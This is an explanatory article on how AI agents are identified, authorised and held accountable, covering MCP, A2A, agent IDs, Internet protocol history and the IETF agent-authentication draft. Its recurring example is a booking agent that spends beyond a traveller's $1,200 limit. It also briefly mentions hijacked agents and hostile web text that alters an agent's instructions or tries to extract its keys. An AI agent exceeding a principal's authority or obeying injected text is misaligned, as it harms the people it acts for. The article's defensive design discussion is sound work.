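# How autonomous AI agents are identified, authorised and held to account across networks

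## What it takes to hold someone responsible for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that acts on other systems with little step-by-step human direction. Agents search the web, run code, send email and spend money, and they increasingly do so through other people's agents. Identity and accountability systems are the technical and legal arrangements that let people dealing with an agent tell whose it is, what it may do, and whom to hold responsible if it does damage.

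Suppose a traveller tells her assistant agent to book three nights in Lisbon for no more than $1,200. The assistant, run by one company, passes the job to a booking agent run by another, which buys a non-refundable package for $1,900. Every message arrived, and the booking company can show that the order came from the assistant, but it is unclear who owes the traveller the extra $700. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give unauthorised purchases by hijacked agents as an example of the incidents they expect to become more common, but the purchase described here could happen without any agent being hijacked.

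The agents connected, meaning that they exchanged messages in a form both could read. Authentication, which means checking that a party is who or what it claims to be, also worked. The first failure was in authorisation, which means deciding whether an authenticated party may do a particular thing. The assistant had authority to spend $1,200, and the booking agent either never learned of the limit or ignored it. The story so far also lacks accountability, an arrangement by which an identified party must answer for an action and bear its consequences. All of this requires identity, meaning an identifier that picks out one party, together with the facts others can check about that party.

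Scholars have had the most trouble defining accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The paper does find a common core, in which one party gives an account that another has a right to demand, and the process moves through phases of information, debate and judgment. In the Lisbon case, the assistant company would hand over its records, the two sides would argue about whether $1,200 was meant to include the flight, and a card issuer or a court would decide. The outcome could be punishment, but the wronged party may want the booking corrected, money, or some assurance that it won't happen again. A good log helps with the information phase but does not by itself secure a refund.

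Several parties might be held responsible. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the traveller. The operator is the party that runs the agent, here the assistant company. The model developer trained the underlying AI model and may be a different firm. The relying party is the service or agent that decides whether to accept another agent's request, here the booking company, which could have asked for proof of the budget and didn't. Each has a defence. The traveller set a limit, the assistant company can blame the model, the developer never saw the order, and the booking company sold a package to a customer it had authenticated. Someone who runs an open model on her own laptop is both principal and operator. The law is of limited help. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, found no jurisdiction with a liability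 framework for autonomous agents.

### Keys, signatures, credentials and tokens

Most proposals for identifying agents draw on the same few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in a contract gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 digest.

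A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the secret key and hands out the public key. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes the digest H(*m*) and combines it with the secret key *sk* to make a signature:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

Anyone with the public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*). The check succeeds only if the matching secret key produced *s* for that message. A valid signature therefore shows that whoever holds the secret key signed this data. It does not show who the holder is, whether the data is true, or whether the holder had the right to sign.

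Someone has to vouch for the link between a key and a party. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the simplest agent identity as a key pair that a trusted party vouches for with its own signature. According to the proposal, the hard part is letting a service check this when it has no trusted party to call on. Web domains offer a way around this because the certificate behind a secure web address already ties a key to a domain name. An operator can therefore put each agent on its own subdomain with its own certificate. Trust then rests on the companies that register domain names.

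A credential is a signed statement about a party, such as who owns an agent. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, gives the example of an "Agent Badge". The badge is a file that names an issuer, an agent and a start date, contains the agent's description, and ends with the issuer's signature. Checking the badge establishes where it came from, but AGNTCY acknowledges that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision.

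A token is a short-lived digital pass that states what its holder may do. The simplest kind, a bearer token, works for anyone who has it, including a thief. Some designs therefore tie the token to a key, and the holder must sign with that key to use it. The Lisbon assistant could have carried a signed token good for "$1,200, this trip, until Friday", and the booking company could have checked it without contacting the traveller.

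### What MCP and A2A settle

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, such as a calendar, a database or a hotel's reservation system. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, though downloads are a better measure of developers' interest than of agents at work. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Its specification lets them discover one another's abilities and manage shared tasks without access to each other's internals. The Lisbon assistant might hire the booking agent over A2A, and the booking agent might reach the hotel over MCP.

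A common claim is that these two protocols settle how agents communicate but not who has authority or who is accountable. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) presents a new design as the authorisation complement to both, much as OAuth, which lets a user give an app limited access without sharing a password, complements the web's basic protocol. AGNTCY goes further, asserting that neither protocol specifies what happens when an agent needs authority it does not have.

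The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) text, *Authorization* (2026), contradicts that last assertion because it includes a rule for an agent that lacks authority. Authorisation is optional, but web-based implementations that support it should follow a set procedure. The server rejects a request that lacks a token and directs the agent's software to an authorisation server. The user approves the request in a browser, the authorisation server issues a token, and the software attaches it to every later request. If the agent then attempts something the token doesn't cover, the server lists the missing permissions and the software can request a broader token.

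The rule covers only one hop, though. An MCP server must check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it, and it must not pass the token on to another service. This is sound security because it stops one server from using a user's permissions at another, but it also means that the traveller's token can't be used beyond the first server. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single delegation well but lacks a way to chain several. MCP is less strict in other areas. Since July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the software that calls a server "should" identify itself on each request, which in a technical standard is a recommendation. Model Context Protocol's overview presents user consent as a principle for implementers to follow.

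Servers using the A2A protocol must authenticate every incoming request, but the 2025 specification did not define how clients obtain their credentials. An agent can publish, and optionally sign, an Agent Card, which is a machine-readable description of its skills and the permissions each one needs. In a demonstration from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, visitors can alter a card and see its SHA-256 digest change, which would make a real signature fail. A2A version 1.0, from March 2026, also lets an agent pause mid-task to ask for authorisation. The request can pass up a chain of paused agents until it reaches a person.

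AGNTCY quotes the working draft of the specification, which leaves the scope, validity and revocation of the permission that person gives to implementers, to whoever issues the credential, or to an extension. Nobody may assume that one approval covers later messages on the same task. An A2A request also has no field for the requested operation, so the receiving agent must infer it from free text. In the Lisbon example, "under $1,200" could be sent as a phrase in a message, and the booking company would have no structured limit to compare with the price. AGNTCY offers a product to fill this gap, but the specification's wording supports its point here.

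The claim is therefore too strong about authority, since both protocols now standardise how to ask for permission and MCP standardises much of how to grant it. But it is right about accountability. Neither protocol's authorisation rules identify a party who must explain a bad booking or pay for it.

### Why agents strain older identity systems

Identity systems for people assume that each person has one body and one name for life. Systems for ordinary software assume that its builders know in advance which services it will call and what permissions it needs. This contrast comes from *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards. Neither assumption holds for an agent, which may discover halfway through a task that it needs access to a hotel's system that no one had anticipated.

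Agents are also easy to copy. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can run many instances at once, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no one can ensure that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) does this with a security chip that protects the key on the user's machine. An agent session that moves to the cloud receives a new credential instead of a copy of the key. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) add that agents can fork into different versions or merge, and they want identity schemes to track an agent's ancestry whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. If a hotel bans an agent that existed for only one second, the ban has no effect unless it also applies to whoever launched the agent.

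Agents create other agents too. If the assistant splits the trip between a flight agent and a hotel agent, each needs a share of the traveller's authority. The grants that pass from her through the assistant to the others form a delegation chain. The usual safeguard is attenuation, the rule that each step may narrow authority but never widen it. Otsuka and colleagues regard the lack of a deployed standard for checking chains of several steps as the central accountability gap. They also separate four kinds of identity that people tend to run together, which the Lisbon case illustrates:

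| Kind of identity | What it picks out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, which many companies may share | Whose agent placed the order |
| Agent | The assistant as its operator configured it, with its instructions and tools | Whether hostile text has changed its instructions |
| Workload | The one running process that sent the order | What that process will do next |
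| Delegated | The traveller's grant of authority | Whether the agent stayed within the grant |

A credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Otsuka and colleagues infer that agent identity needs to be designed from first principles, which seems to go too far. People are unpredictable too, and a passport does not guarantee how its holder will behave. It is useful because the holder remains the same person over time, owns things and can appear in court. Agents lack those properties, which is a reason to link them to someone who has them. The same review rates an existing method for identifying running processes as ready for production use, so at least some of the existing technology can be used for agents.

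According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the password-like strings that software uses to log in. When agents share a key, even the operator cannot tell from the key alone which one acted.

### The origin of agent IDs

The case for agent IDs predates most of these systems. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued for identifiers that let people and programs recognise when they are dealing with an agent. It focused on deployers, the companies that run agents for users, because they can usually see all of an agent's inputs and outputs.

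Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed IDs for single instances of AI systems, where an instance is roughly one chat session. User accounts cannot distinguish between two agents that work for the same user. Each ID holds a unique identifier and attributes such as the deployer's name, safety certificates or past incidents. It could also link a "descendant" instance to the "ancestor" that created it, so that an investigator who finds one message from an automated influence campaign could trace the rest.

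Such an ID is useful only if the receiver knows that nobody altered it on the way, that its claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forged authorship. An attacker could still attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To address this, Chan and colleagues looked to existing standards for binding a statement to a piece of content. The receiver must still decide whether to trust the ID's author.

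They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact real people, and wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs. But when IDs are optional, people who plan to misuse an agent have the most reason to leave them off. Requiring IDs has drawbacks too. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that less anonymity can endanger personal safety and deter whistleblowers, and that IDs can be stolen.

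The 2025 paper treats IDs as part of "agent infrastructure", the technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world. It compares training a model to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. One function of this infrastructure is attribution, in which identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, certification supports claims about the agent's behaviour, and an ID carries both. The paper argues that existing tools are inadequate because an OAuth token belongs to one service and cannot follow an agent to the next, while several users may share one Internet address. It also acknowledges that certification can be unreliable, citing evidence that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a commercial certifier, were less trustworthy than websites without one.

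Since then, AGNTCY has built its badges. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) has described a national layer in China through which people can voluntarily bind an agent's public key to their verified identity. However, Hadfield and colleagues still called such efforts early-stage in August 2026.

### Four questions

Proposals in this field use such different vocabulary that it helps to ask the same plain questions about each one, and about lawsuits and accidents.

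1. **Who is acting?** An answer may identify a model, a configured agent, a running process or a company, and a relying party needs to know which.
2. **On whose authority?** For the Lisbon order this means the traveller's grant, its $1,200 limit, and proof that both survived the handover to the second company.
3. **What evidence remains?** The IETF's *AGTP-IDENTIFIERS* (2026), another draft proposal, describes the dispute in which a customer or supplier attributes an action to an agent and the operator denies the link. Evidence has to hold up against a party with a motive to disown it.
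4. **Who bears the consequences?** Someone has to refund the $700 or absorb it, and if no rule or contract allocates the loss, it stays with the traveller.

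## How the Internet separated delivery from reliability and left accountability out

The Internet's own protocols settle almost none of these four questions. Their designers were trying to get data across many separate networks that each lose some of it. Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn in the 1970s, now recommends that design as a guide for AI agents.

### Delivery and repair

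A computer that sends a file over the Internet first cuts it into packets, small blocks of data that each begin with a header containing a source address and a destination address. Under the Internet Protocol (IP), routers, the machines that join networks, read the destination address and pass the packet to a neighbour that is closer to it. An overloaded router drops packets. Packets can also arrive twice, damaged or out of order, and IP offers no guarantee against any of this.

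The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) recovers lost data and runs only on the two computers at the ends of a connection. The sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything not acknowledged within a set time. The receiver uses the numbers to put the data back in order and discard duplicates.

Suppose a file fills ten packets and the network loses each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With IP alone, the chance that all ten arrive is

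0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about two files in three arrive with a hole in them. TCP resends the missing packets. Every packet needs a first send, one in ten needs a second, one in a hundred a third, and the average is

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11

sends per packet, as long as acknowledgements never go missing. If the network loses one acknowledgement in ten as well, a round trip succeeds with probability 0.81 and the average rises to about 1.23. Some packets then reach the receiver twice, which is one reason for the numbering. Either way, a modest amount of extra traffic turns a file that usually fails into one that nearly always gets through. TCP can't mend a cut cable, but it can at least report that the transfer failed.

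TCP and IP began as a single protocol. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explains that the designers divided it because some uses did not want reliability. In a voice call, a resent packet arrives too late to play, and the listener would rather have a tiny gap than a pause. If the network had guaranteed perfect delivery, it would have delayed every call. Separating delivery from reliability let a file transfer use TCP while a call used a simpler protocol on top of IP.

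### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave this arrangement a general justification in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end of a connection, so building such a function into the network can at best improve performance.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a "careful file transfer" from one computer's disk to another's. The network might damage the data, but so might the disk, the memory, or the program that copies the file, and either computer might crash halfway. A perfect network would remove only the first of these risks. The receiving application still has to compute a checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) for the file it has written to disk, compare it with the sender's, and start again if they differ.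 This check also catches errors introduced by the network.

Saltzer and colleagues had seen programmers skip this step. A network at MIT checked each packet on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data internally, where no check applied. An operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and the owners of the damaged files had to correct them by hand against old printouts.

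Checks inside the network can still save many transmissions. If a packet must cross ten links that each lose a tenth of what they carry, it survives the trip with the same probability as before, 0.35. If only the original sender can resend, delivery takes about 18.7 link transmissions on average, because each loss wastes all the progress up to that point. If each link repeats its own losses, it takes about 11.1. The second design is better on such a bad path, but the MIT gateway would have corrupted the file under either. Saltzer and colleagues treated the choice as an engineering trade-off and called their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. Some twenty years later, Reed, Saltzer and Clark repeated in *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments* that such arguments give structure to a design problem but do not solve it.

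Both ends of the file transfer want it to succeed. A critic quoted in the 2014 blog post *End to end arguments in system design*, which shares the paper's title, attacks the argument on this point. TCP senders are supposed to slow down when the network is congested, and the critic considers it naive to expect commercial users to sacrifice their own speed for strangers. On this view, the network must protect its users from one another, and the right place for a function depends on who is responsible for it and whom that party can trust. This seems right, and it matters more for accountability than for congestion, because while a sender who wants a file to arrive will resend it, an attacker will not willingly identify itself.

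### Why the simple network spread

IP requires only that the underlying networks carry packets of reasonable size and deliver most of them, so an operator could connect an existing network without rebuilding it. Developers could also introduce new applications without network operators' permission, because routers did not need application-specific support. In the Communications of the ACM article *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, Ericsson executive Mallik Tatipamula and Cerf argue that TCP/IP beat its rivals because it was lightweight, pragmatic and easy to deploy anywhere.

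Simplicity was probably not the only reason TCP/IP won. According to Computer History Museum's *Protocol Wars*, the favourite in the early 1980s was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards backed by most governments and by Europe's telephone monopolies. The Internet's volunteers could develop in months what took OSI's committees years, though some potential adopters stayed away because nobody seemed to be in charge. In BTW Media's *The father of the internet interview with Vint Cerf*, Cerf recalled "lots of fights" and credited commercialisation with giving TCP/IP the edge. The two explanations are compatible if simplicity made the protocols cheap for companies to build and sell, but we cannot tell from this history whether a simple design would have won without the companies.

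### Accountability in last place

Clark's paper lists the designers' goals in order of importance. The main goal was to connect existing networks so that many users could share them. Seven secondary goals followed, and the first was to keep communication going when networks or gateways failed. The next five were to support several types of service, accommodate many kinds of network, let different organisations manage their own parts, keep costs down, and make it easy to attach a computer. Accountability for the use of resources came last.

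The goals were ranked in this order because the customer was the US Department of Defense. An army at war, Clark reasons, cares more about getting resources quickly than about accounting for their use in detail. He adds that the designers of a commercial network would have put these goals at the opposite end of the list.

By accountability Clark meant accounting, such as records of who sent how much traffic over whose network, rather than having to answer for harm. His ranking is therefore weak evidence that the designers considered tracing wrongdoers and rejected the idea. It shows that they gave little attention even to the simpler task of measuring use.

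Cryptography could have helped with identity. Cerf has said that he would have liked to include public keys but doubted he could have "gotten away with" it at the time. "So today we have to retrofit," he told journalists at a 2016 press conference, according to a report that SoylentNews reproduces.

### Why a packet's source can be false

The sender's computer writes the source address into each packet, and routers need only the destination address to forward it. A sender can therefore write in someone else's address, much as anyone can put a false return address on an envelope.

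Forging a source address has a limit, since replies go to the false address. TCP opens each connection with an exchange of messages in both directions, so a forger who never sees the replies will usually fail to connect. But some attacks don't need replies. An attacker can send short requests to thousands of servers with the victim's address as the source, and the servers will overwhelm the victim with their replies. Network operators can filter out packets whose source address does not belong to the customer sending them. Such filtering had only limited success, which *Accountable Internet Protocol (AIP)* (Andersen, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2008) attributes to the need for operators to configure their filters correctly.

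Even a genuine IP address identifies only a connection point. In the Lisbon booking, it might lead to the assistant company's data centre. Nothing in the packet would show the traveller's authority or her spending limit. Neither IP nor TCP keeps a record that could be used in a later dispute.

### Addresses made from keys

Andersen and colleagues asked how the network layer would look if accountability had been a primary goal. They defined the problem as the Internet's inability "to associate an action with the responsible entity" and proposed the Accountable Internet Protocol as a replacement for IP.

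Each address in their design has two main parts, written AD:EID. The AD identifies an "accountability domain", a network under one administration, such as a campus. The EID identifies one host, meaning one computer. Both are hashes of public keys:

AD = H(*pk* of the domain)

EID = H(*pk* of the host)

Each part is 160 bits long: 144 bits of hash, 8 bits for the version of the cryptography, and 8 bits that distinguish between a host's network connections. Routers use the AD to get a packet to the right domain and the EID to find the host inside it. Because the address comes from the key, a host can prove it owns an address by signing with the matching secret key. Anyone can check the proof without consulting a registry. Andersen and colleagues wanted to avoid registries because operators had not kept existing ones accurate.

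The first router that a packet meets carries out the main check on its source:

1. The router receives a packet from a host that it has not checked recently. It drops the packet and sends back a challenge.
2. The challenge is a keyed hash of the two addresses, the packet's own hash and the connection on which it arrived. Only the router knows the key, which it changes about once a minute, so it can recognise its own challenge later without storing it.
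3. The host looks through its record of recently sent packets. If it did send this one, it signs the challenge with its secret key and returns it along with its public key.
4. The router confirms that the public key hashes to the claimed EID and that the signature is valid. It remembers the result, and the host sends the packet again.

A forger fails at the third step because it lacks the secret key that matches the address. The real owner will not sign either, because it has no record of the packet.

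Domains also check traffic at their borders. A domain accepts a packet if it trusts the neighbouring domain to have checked it. Otherwise, it checks whether the packet arrived on the connection it would use to reach the source address. If that test fails too, it sends a challenge like the one above. To save memory, a router that has approved many hosts from one domain starts to accept every address in that domain. An outsider who controls enough machines there could exploit this to forge the addresses of other machines in the domain.

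### The shut-off message

Correct addresses do not stop real machines from flooding a victim with unwanted packets. Many such floods come from computers that criminals have taken over without their owners' knowledge. The design therefore gives the victim a way to make the sender stop.

The victim signs a shut-off message that contains the hash of a packet it has just received and a duration of up to five minutes. A special network card in the sending computer checks the signature and looks for the hash in its record of recent packets. If it finds a match, it blocks further traffic to that victim for the specified time. The hash stops people from using the message to block traffic from machines that never contacted them. The card's record is compact and can produce a false match, but Andersen and colleagues calculate the chance at about 1 in 35 million with 8 megabytes of memory. Changing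 the card's software requires physical access, so an intruder who has taken over the computer remotely cannot turn off the block.

All of this depends on the computer's owner meaning well and having bought the card. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that the design will not stop particularly determined attackers, and that victims will still need remedies outside the network. A host can also create unlimited new key pairs, and therefore unlimited new addresses, so they suggest that the first router limit how many new addresses each connection may announce. A hotel that bans a short-lived agent faces the same problem, because a new key takes almost no effort to create.

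"Accountability" in this design covers less than it does for the traveller. A valid address shows which key a packet came from, but not who owns the machine or who it is acting for. Routers store the result of a successful check for a while and then discard it, so little evidence remains for a court to examine. The only consequence built into the protocol is that the machine stops sending for a few minutes. The protocol doesn't require anyone to explain what happened or pay for any harm.

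### Evaluation and fate

Much of the evaluation concerns whether routers could handle the change, since longer addresses and stored keys take up memory. Andersen and colleagues assumed that the Internet's routing table would keep growing by 17% a year and used the semiconductor industry's forecasts for hardware. The table below gives their projections for the routing memory of one router with 20 neighbours.

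| Design and year | Memory | Cost of memory |
|---|---|---|
| IP, 2007 | 0.386 GB | $30 |
| IP, 2020 | 2.9 GB | $7 |
| Accountable Internet Protocol, 2020 | 7 GB | $17 |
| The same, if routes become longer | 8.2 GB | $21 |

So the new design would need more than twice as much memory as IP in 2020, but that memory would cost less than IP's had in 2007. Verifying signatures looked harder, because a router that restarted would need about 66 seconds to check the routes from all its neighbours, even with 2020 processors. The researchers conceded that this might require special hardware. They also announced test routes on the live Internet to see whether operators relied on a way of splitting up addresses that the new design would rule out, and found no sign of it. These results support the claim that the design was affordable, but they do not show how well the source checks or the shut-off message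 would work against real attackers.

The protocol never replaced IP, and Andersen and colleagues did not expect it to in the short run. They acknowledged that existing routers might be unable to run it, and compared hopes of replacing IP soon to building castles in the air. The project to design, implement and test the protocol ran until 2012, according to CPS-VO's *Towards a More Accountable Internet*.

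Incentives probably worked against it too, because the owner of a computer would pay for the special network card, while the benefit would go to strangers whom that computer might one day attack. Even changes with obvious benefits come slowly at this layer. The Internet was running out of addresses, and version 6 of IP mainly provides more of them, yet Cerf in 2016 called the move to it a "painful, 20-year process". Networks could join easily because the common layer was simple, but everyone now depends on that layer, which makes it hard to add accountability.

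### Cerf on agents and the early Internet

Cerf compares the current state of AI agents to the time before TCP/IP became the standard, with incompatible systems and no agreed way to connect them. Tatipamula and Cerf recommend separate layers for models, agents and applications, with a simple core and the intelligence at the edges. They want an equivalent of TCP's resending of lost data for AI systems, including backup agents that take over when one fails. They also call for neutral registries of agent IDs, modelled on the bodies that hand out Internet addresses. Cerf predicted at a conference on 30 June 2026 that agents from different developers would revive demand for common standards, as reported in CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026).

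Cerf also describes problems that TCP never had to solve. Agents often exchange instructions in ordinary language, and in Financial Express' *Father of Internet has retired with a final warning* he warns that English is too ambiguous for this. He compares it to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as it is whispered from one player to the next. TCP can detect a missing packet from a gap in the sequence numbers, but it can't detect that "under $1,200" became "around $1,200" between two agents, because every packet arrived intact. Cerf proposes a precise, formal language for agents.

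Resending is also riskier when the message is an order. TCP discards duplicate packets, but Saltzer and colleagues pointed out that it cannot recognise duplicates the application creates. If an impatient user submits the same request twice, the network treats the two requests as separate messages. Similarly, if a backup agent repeats the Lisbon booking because the first agent stopped responding, the traveller may end up with two packages. This part of the comparison therefore works only if the booking company can recognise a repeated order. Whether the Internet's layers suit agents at all is a wider question for designs such as InterSAGE.

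The largest difference concerns punishment. InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a video interview, reports Cerf's view that society has no way to discipline an AI system, and no penalty comparable to a parent taking away a child's phone. He concludes that a person or a company must always answer for an agent that spends money or makes a deal, and he wants audit trails that would stand up in court. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Cerf joined a project to build a lasting identity layer that would let websites find out who is behind an agent.

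## The IETF draft on agent authentication

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), six engineers from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, think that most of the parts of an identity layer for agents already exist. Cerf and his partners, by contrast, want to build a new layer. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* sets out how to combine existing mechanisms and proposes no new protocol. The six complain that agent projects keep reinventing what identity engineers built long ago.

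The IETF draft on agent authentication treats an agent as a workload, meaning running software that does a job. Server programs have been proving their identity to one another for years, and an agent can do it the same way. An agent differs from other workloads in that it consults a language model in a loop. The program sends the model the user's request, the model picks a tool, and the program calls the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the job is done.

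The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has adopted the text of Kasselman and colleagues and renamed it draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, their name for all the functions that an agent's identity needs. The group will now work on the text, which may still change a good deal. The account below follows the July 2026 version, the last before the renaming. Okta and Ping Identity sell identity software built on these standards, so they have a commercial reason to prefer reusing them, though reuse is also cheaper for their customers.

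### OAuth and borrowed passwords

Before OAuth, a website that wanted to import someone's contacts would often ask for her email password. The site could then read, send and delete her mail, and she could stop it only by changing the password, which also cut off every other app that used it. With OAuth, the email provider gives the site a token that lets it access only her contacts.

The standard involves four parties. The user owns the account, and the client is the app that wants access, here the agent. The resource server provides the data or service, such as the booking company's system. The authorisation server logs the user in, asks for her consent and issues tokens. When a user delegates a task, the exchange runs as follows:

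1. The agent sends the traveller's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. She logs in there, so the agent never sees her password, and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the agent with a short-lived code.
4. The agent passes the code directly to the authorisation server and proves its own identity. It receives an access token in return.
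5. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the booking company checks it before acting.

The extra step of issuing a code is useful because browsers can leak, and someone who steals the code cannot redeem it without also authenticating as the agent.

Kasselman and colleagues want the access token to name both the user and the agent. In the Lisbon case, its main fields might look like this:

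| Field | Lisbon example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The traveller's account | Whose authority the agent is using |
| client_id | The assistant's identifier | Which agent is acting |
| aud | The booking company's system | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | Make bookings | What the agent may do |
| exp | 3.15 this afternoon | When the token stops working |

If an agent logs in with the traveller's password, or copies a token from her browser, the distinction between the first two rows disappears because the booking company cannot tell the agent from the traveller. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the same problem in an office, where a log may show that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent did it. If the traveller disputes the $1,900 charge, the company's records show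 her making the purchase. She could also blame the agent for a purchase she made herself. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot credibly deny what it did.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their personal and work credentials as a common pattern. Developers also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which lets the agents do almost anything the developers can. An employer can forbid these practices, but a shop has little control over its customers' agents. NIST reports broad agreement that the secure option for consumers must therefore also be the easy one.

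Tobin South and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a companion standard through which an app learns who has logged in. They use three linked tokens: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that this user authorised this agent and within what limits. They also wanted to turn instructions in ordinary language into structured permissions that people could review. Kasselman and colleagues identify the user and the agent more simply, with two fields of an ordinary access token, but leave the translation of instructions to others.

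### An identity of the agent's own

In step 4 the agent has to prove its own identity. Kasselman and colleagues use SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) for this step. Companies already use SPIFFE to name the programs on their servers. The WIMSE group is turning the SPIFFE model into IETF standards and, according to the software-standards site API Evangelist, specifying the message formats that SPIFFE left to each deployment.

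A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, which is the organisation or part of one that vouches for the workload, and a path that identifies the workload within that domain. The draft requires every agent to have exactly one SPIFFE identifier. Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a key.

When the assistant company starts an agent, a provisioning service first inspects it. The service may check the machine, the software and its configuration, and for risky work it may require signed evidence from the hardware. If the agent passes, the service issues a short-lived credential that binds the agent's identifier to a public key. The agent keeps the matching private key. The service can inspect the agent again at each renewal, so an agent that no longer passes loses its identity when its last credential expires, within about an hour,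 even if nobody revokes it.

Short lifetimes limit the damage from stolen credentials. A credential stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is 30 minutes for a credential that lasts an hour and six months for an API key that lasts a year. A key-bound credential is also useless to a thief who lacks the secret key. Kasselman and colleagues call permanent API keys an "antipattern", a common solution that engineers should avoid.

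The draft says the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, a rule with no equivalent for ordinary software. The program around the model holds the key and does the signing, so a hostile web page cannot cause the model to reveal it.

### The booking request

The traveller types her instruction, which Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's mission. The agent then works out which services and permissions it needs. The draft doesn't cover how it does this, and the $1,200 limit could easily get lost at this step because "make bookings" doesn't specify an amount. NIST mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows much finer permissions than a scope. The agent could use it to request authority for one booking of up to $1,200, but a developer has to build the agent to do so.

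Once the agent has its access token, it must present the token to the booking company and prove who it is. It can prove its identity when it opens the connection by using mutual TLS, the version used between programs, in which both sides show a certificate rather than only the server, as on an ordinary secure website. But large companies often route traffic through a machine that ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one behind it, so the booking system sees that machine's certificate instead of the agent's.

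The agent can avoid this problem by signing each request separately. WIMSE's format for such a proof amounts to

*p* = Sign(*sk*, [recipient, expiry time, unique number, H(credential), H(token)])

where *sk* is the agent's secret key and H is a hash function. The recipient's name stops another service from reusing the proof, and the expiry time and unique number stop anyone from replaying it. The hash of the token, which is optional, ties this permission to this agent. The booking company checks the signature, then checks that the token comes from an authorisation server it accepts, has not expired and covers bookings. It should also compare the agent that signed with the agent that the token names, because a thief with a stolen token would fail that comparison.

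Several programs inside the booking company may then handle the order. If they pass the access token around, it might end up in a log file, where an attacker could find it and start a new transaction for a larger amount. The company can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid for one transaction with fixed details, including the price. This protects the order from tampering after it arrives, but if the agent itself asks for the $1,900 package, the transaction token will carry $1,900.

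If the hotel relies on a different authorisation server, the agent exchanges its token for a signed grant and presents the grant to that server to get a new token. This partly fills the gap that Otsuka and colleagues found in OAuth, though the Agent Identity Protocol deals more directly with authority that passes through several agents.

### Logs and revocation

The draft requires every deployment to keep tamper-evident logs. These must record at least the agent, the user if there is one, the tool or service, the action requested, the decision, the time and a number that links related events. They must also record any risk assessment behind the decision and any later revocation.

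This list does not include the user's original instruction. An investigator could establish that the assistant requested a booking on the traveller's behalf and that the server allowed it, but could not tell from the minimum record whether she had set a limit of $1,200. But Kasselman and colleagues want operators to be able to reconstruct a complete task, so a careful company would probably keep the instruction as well.

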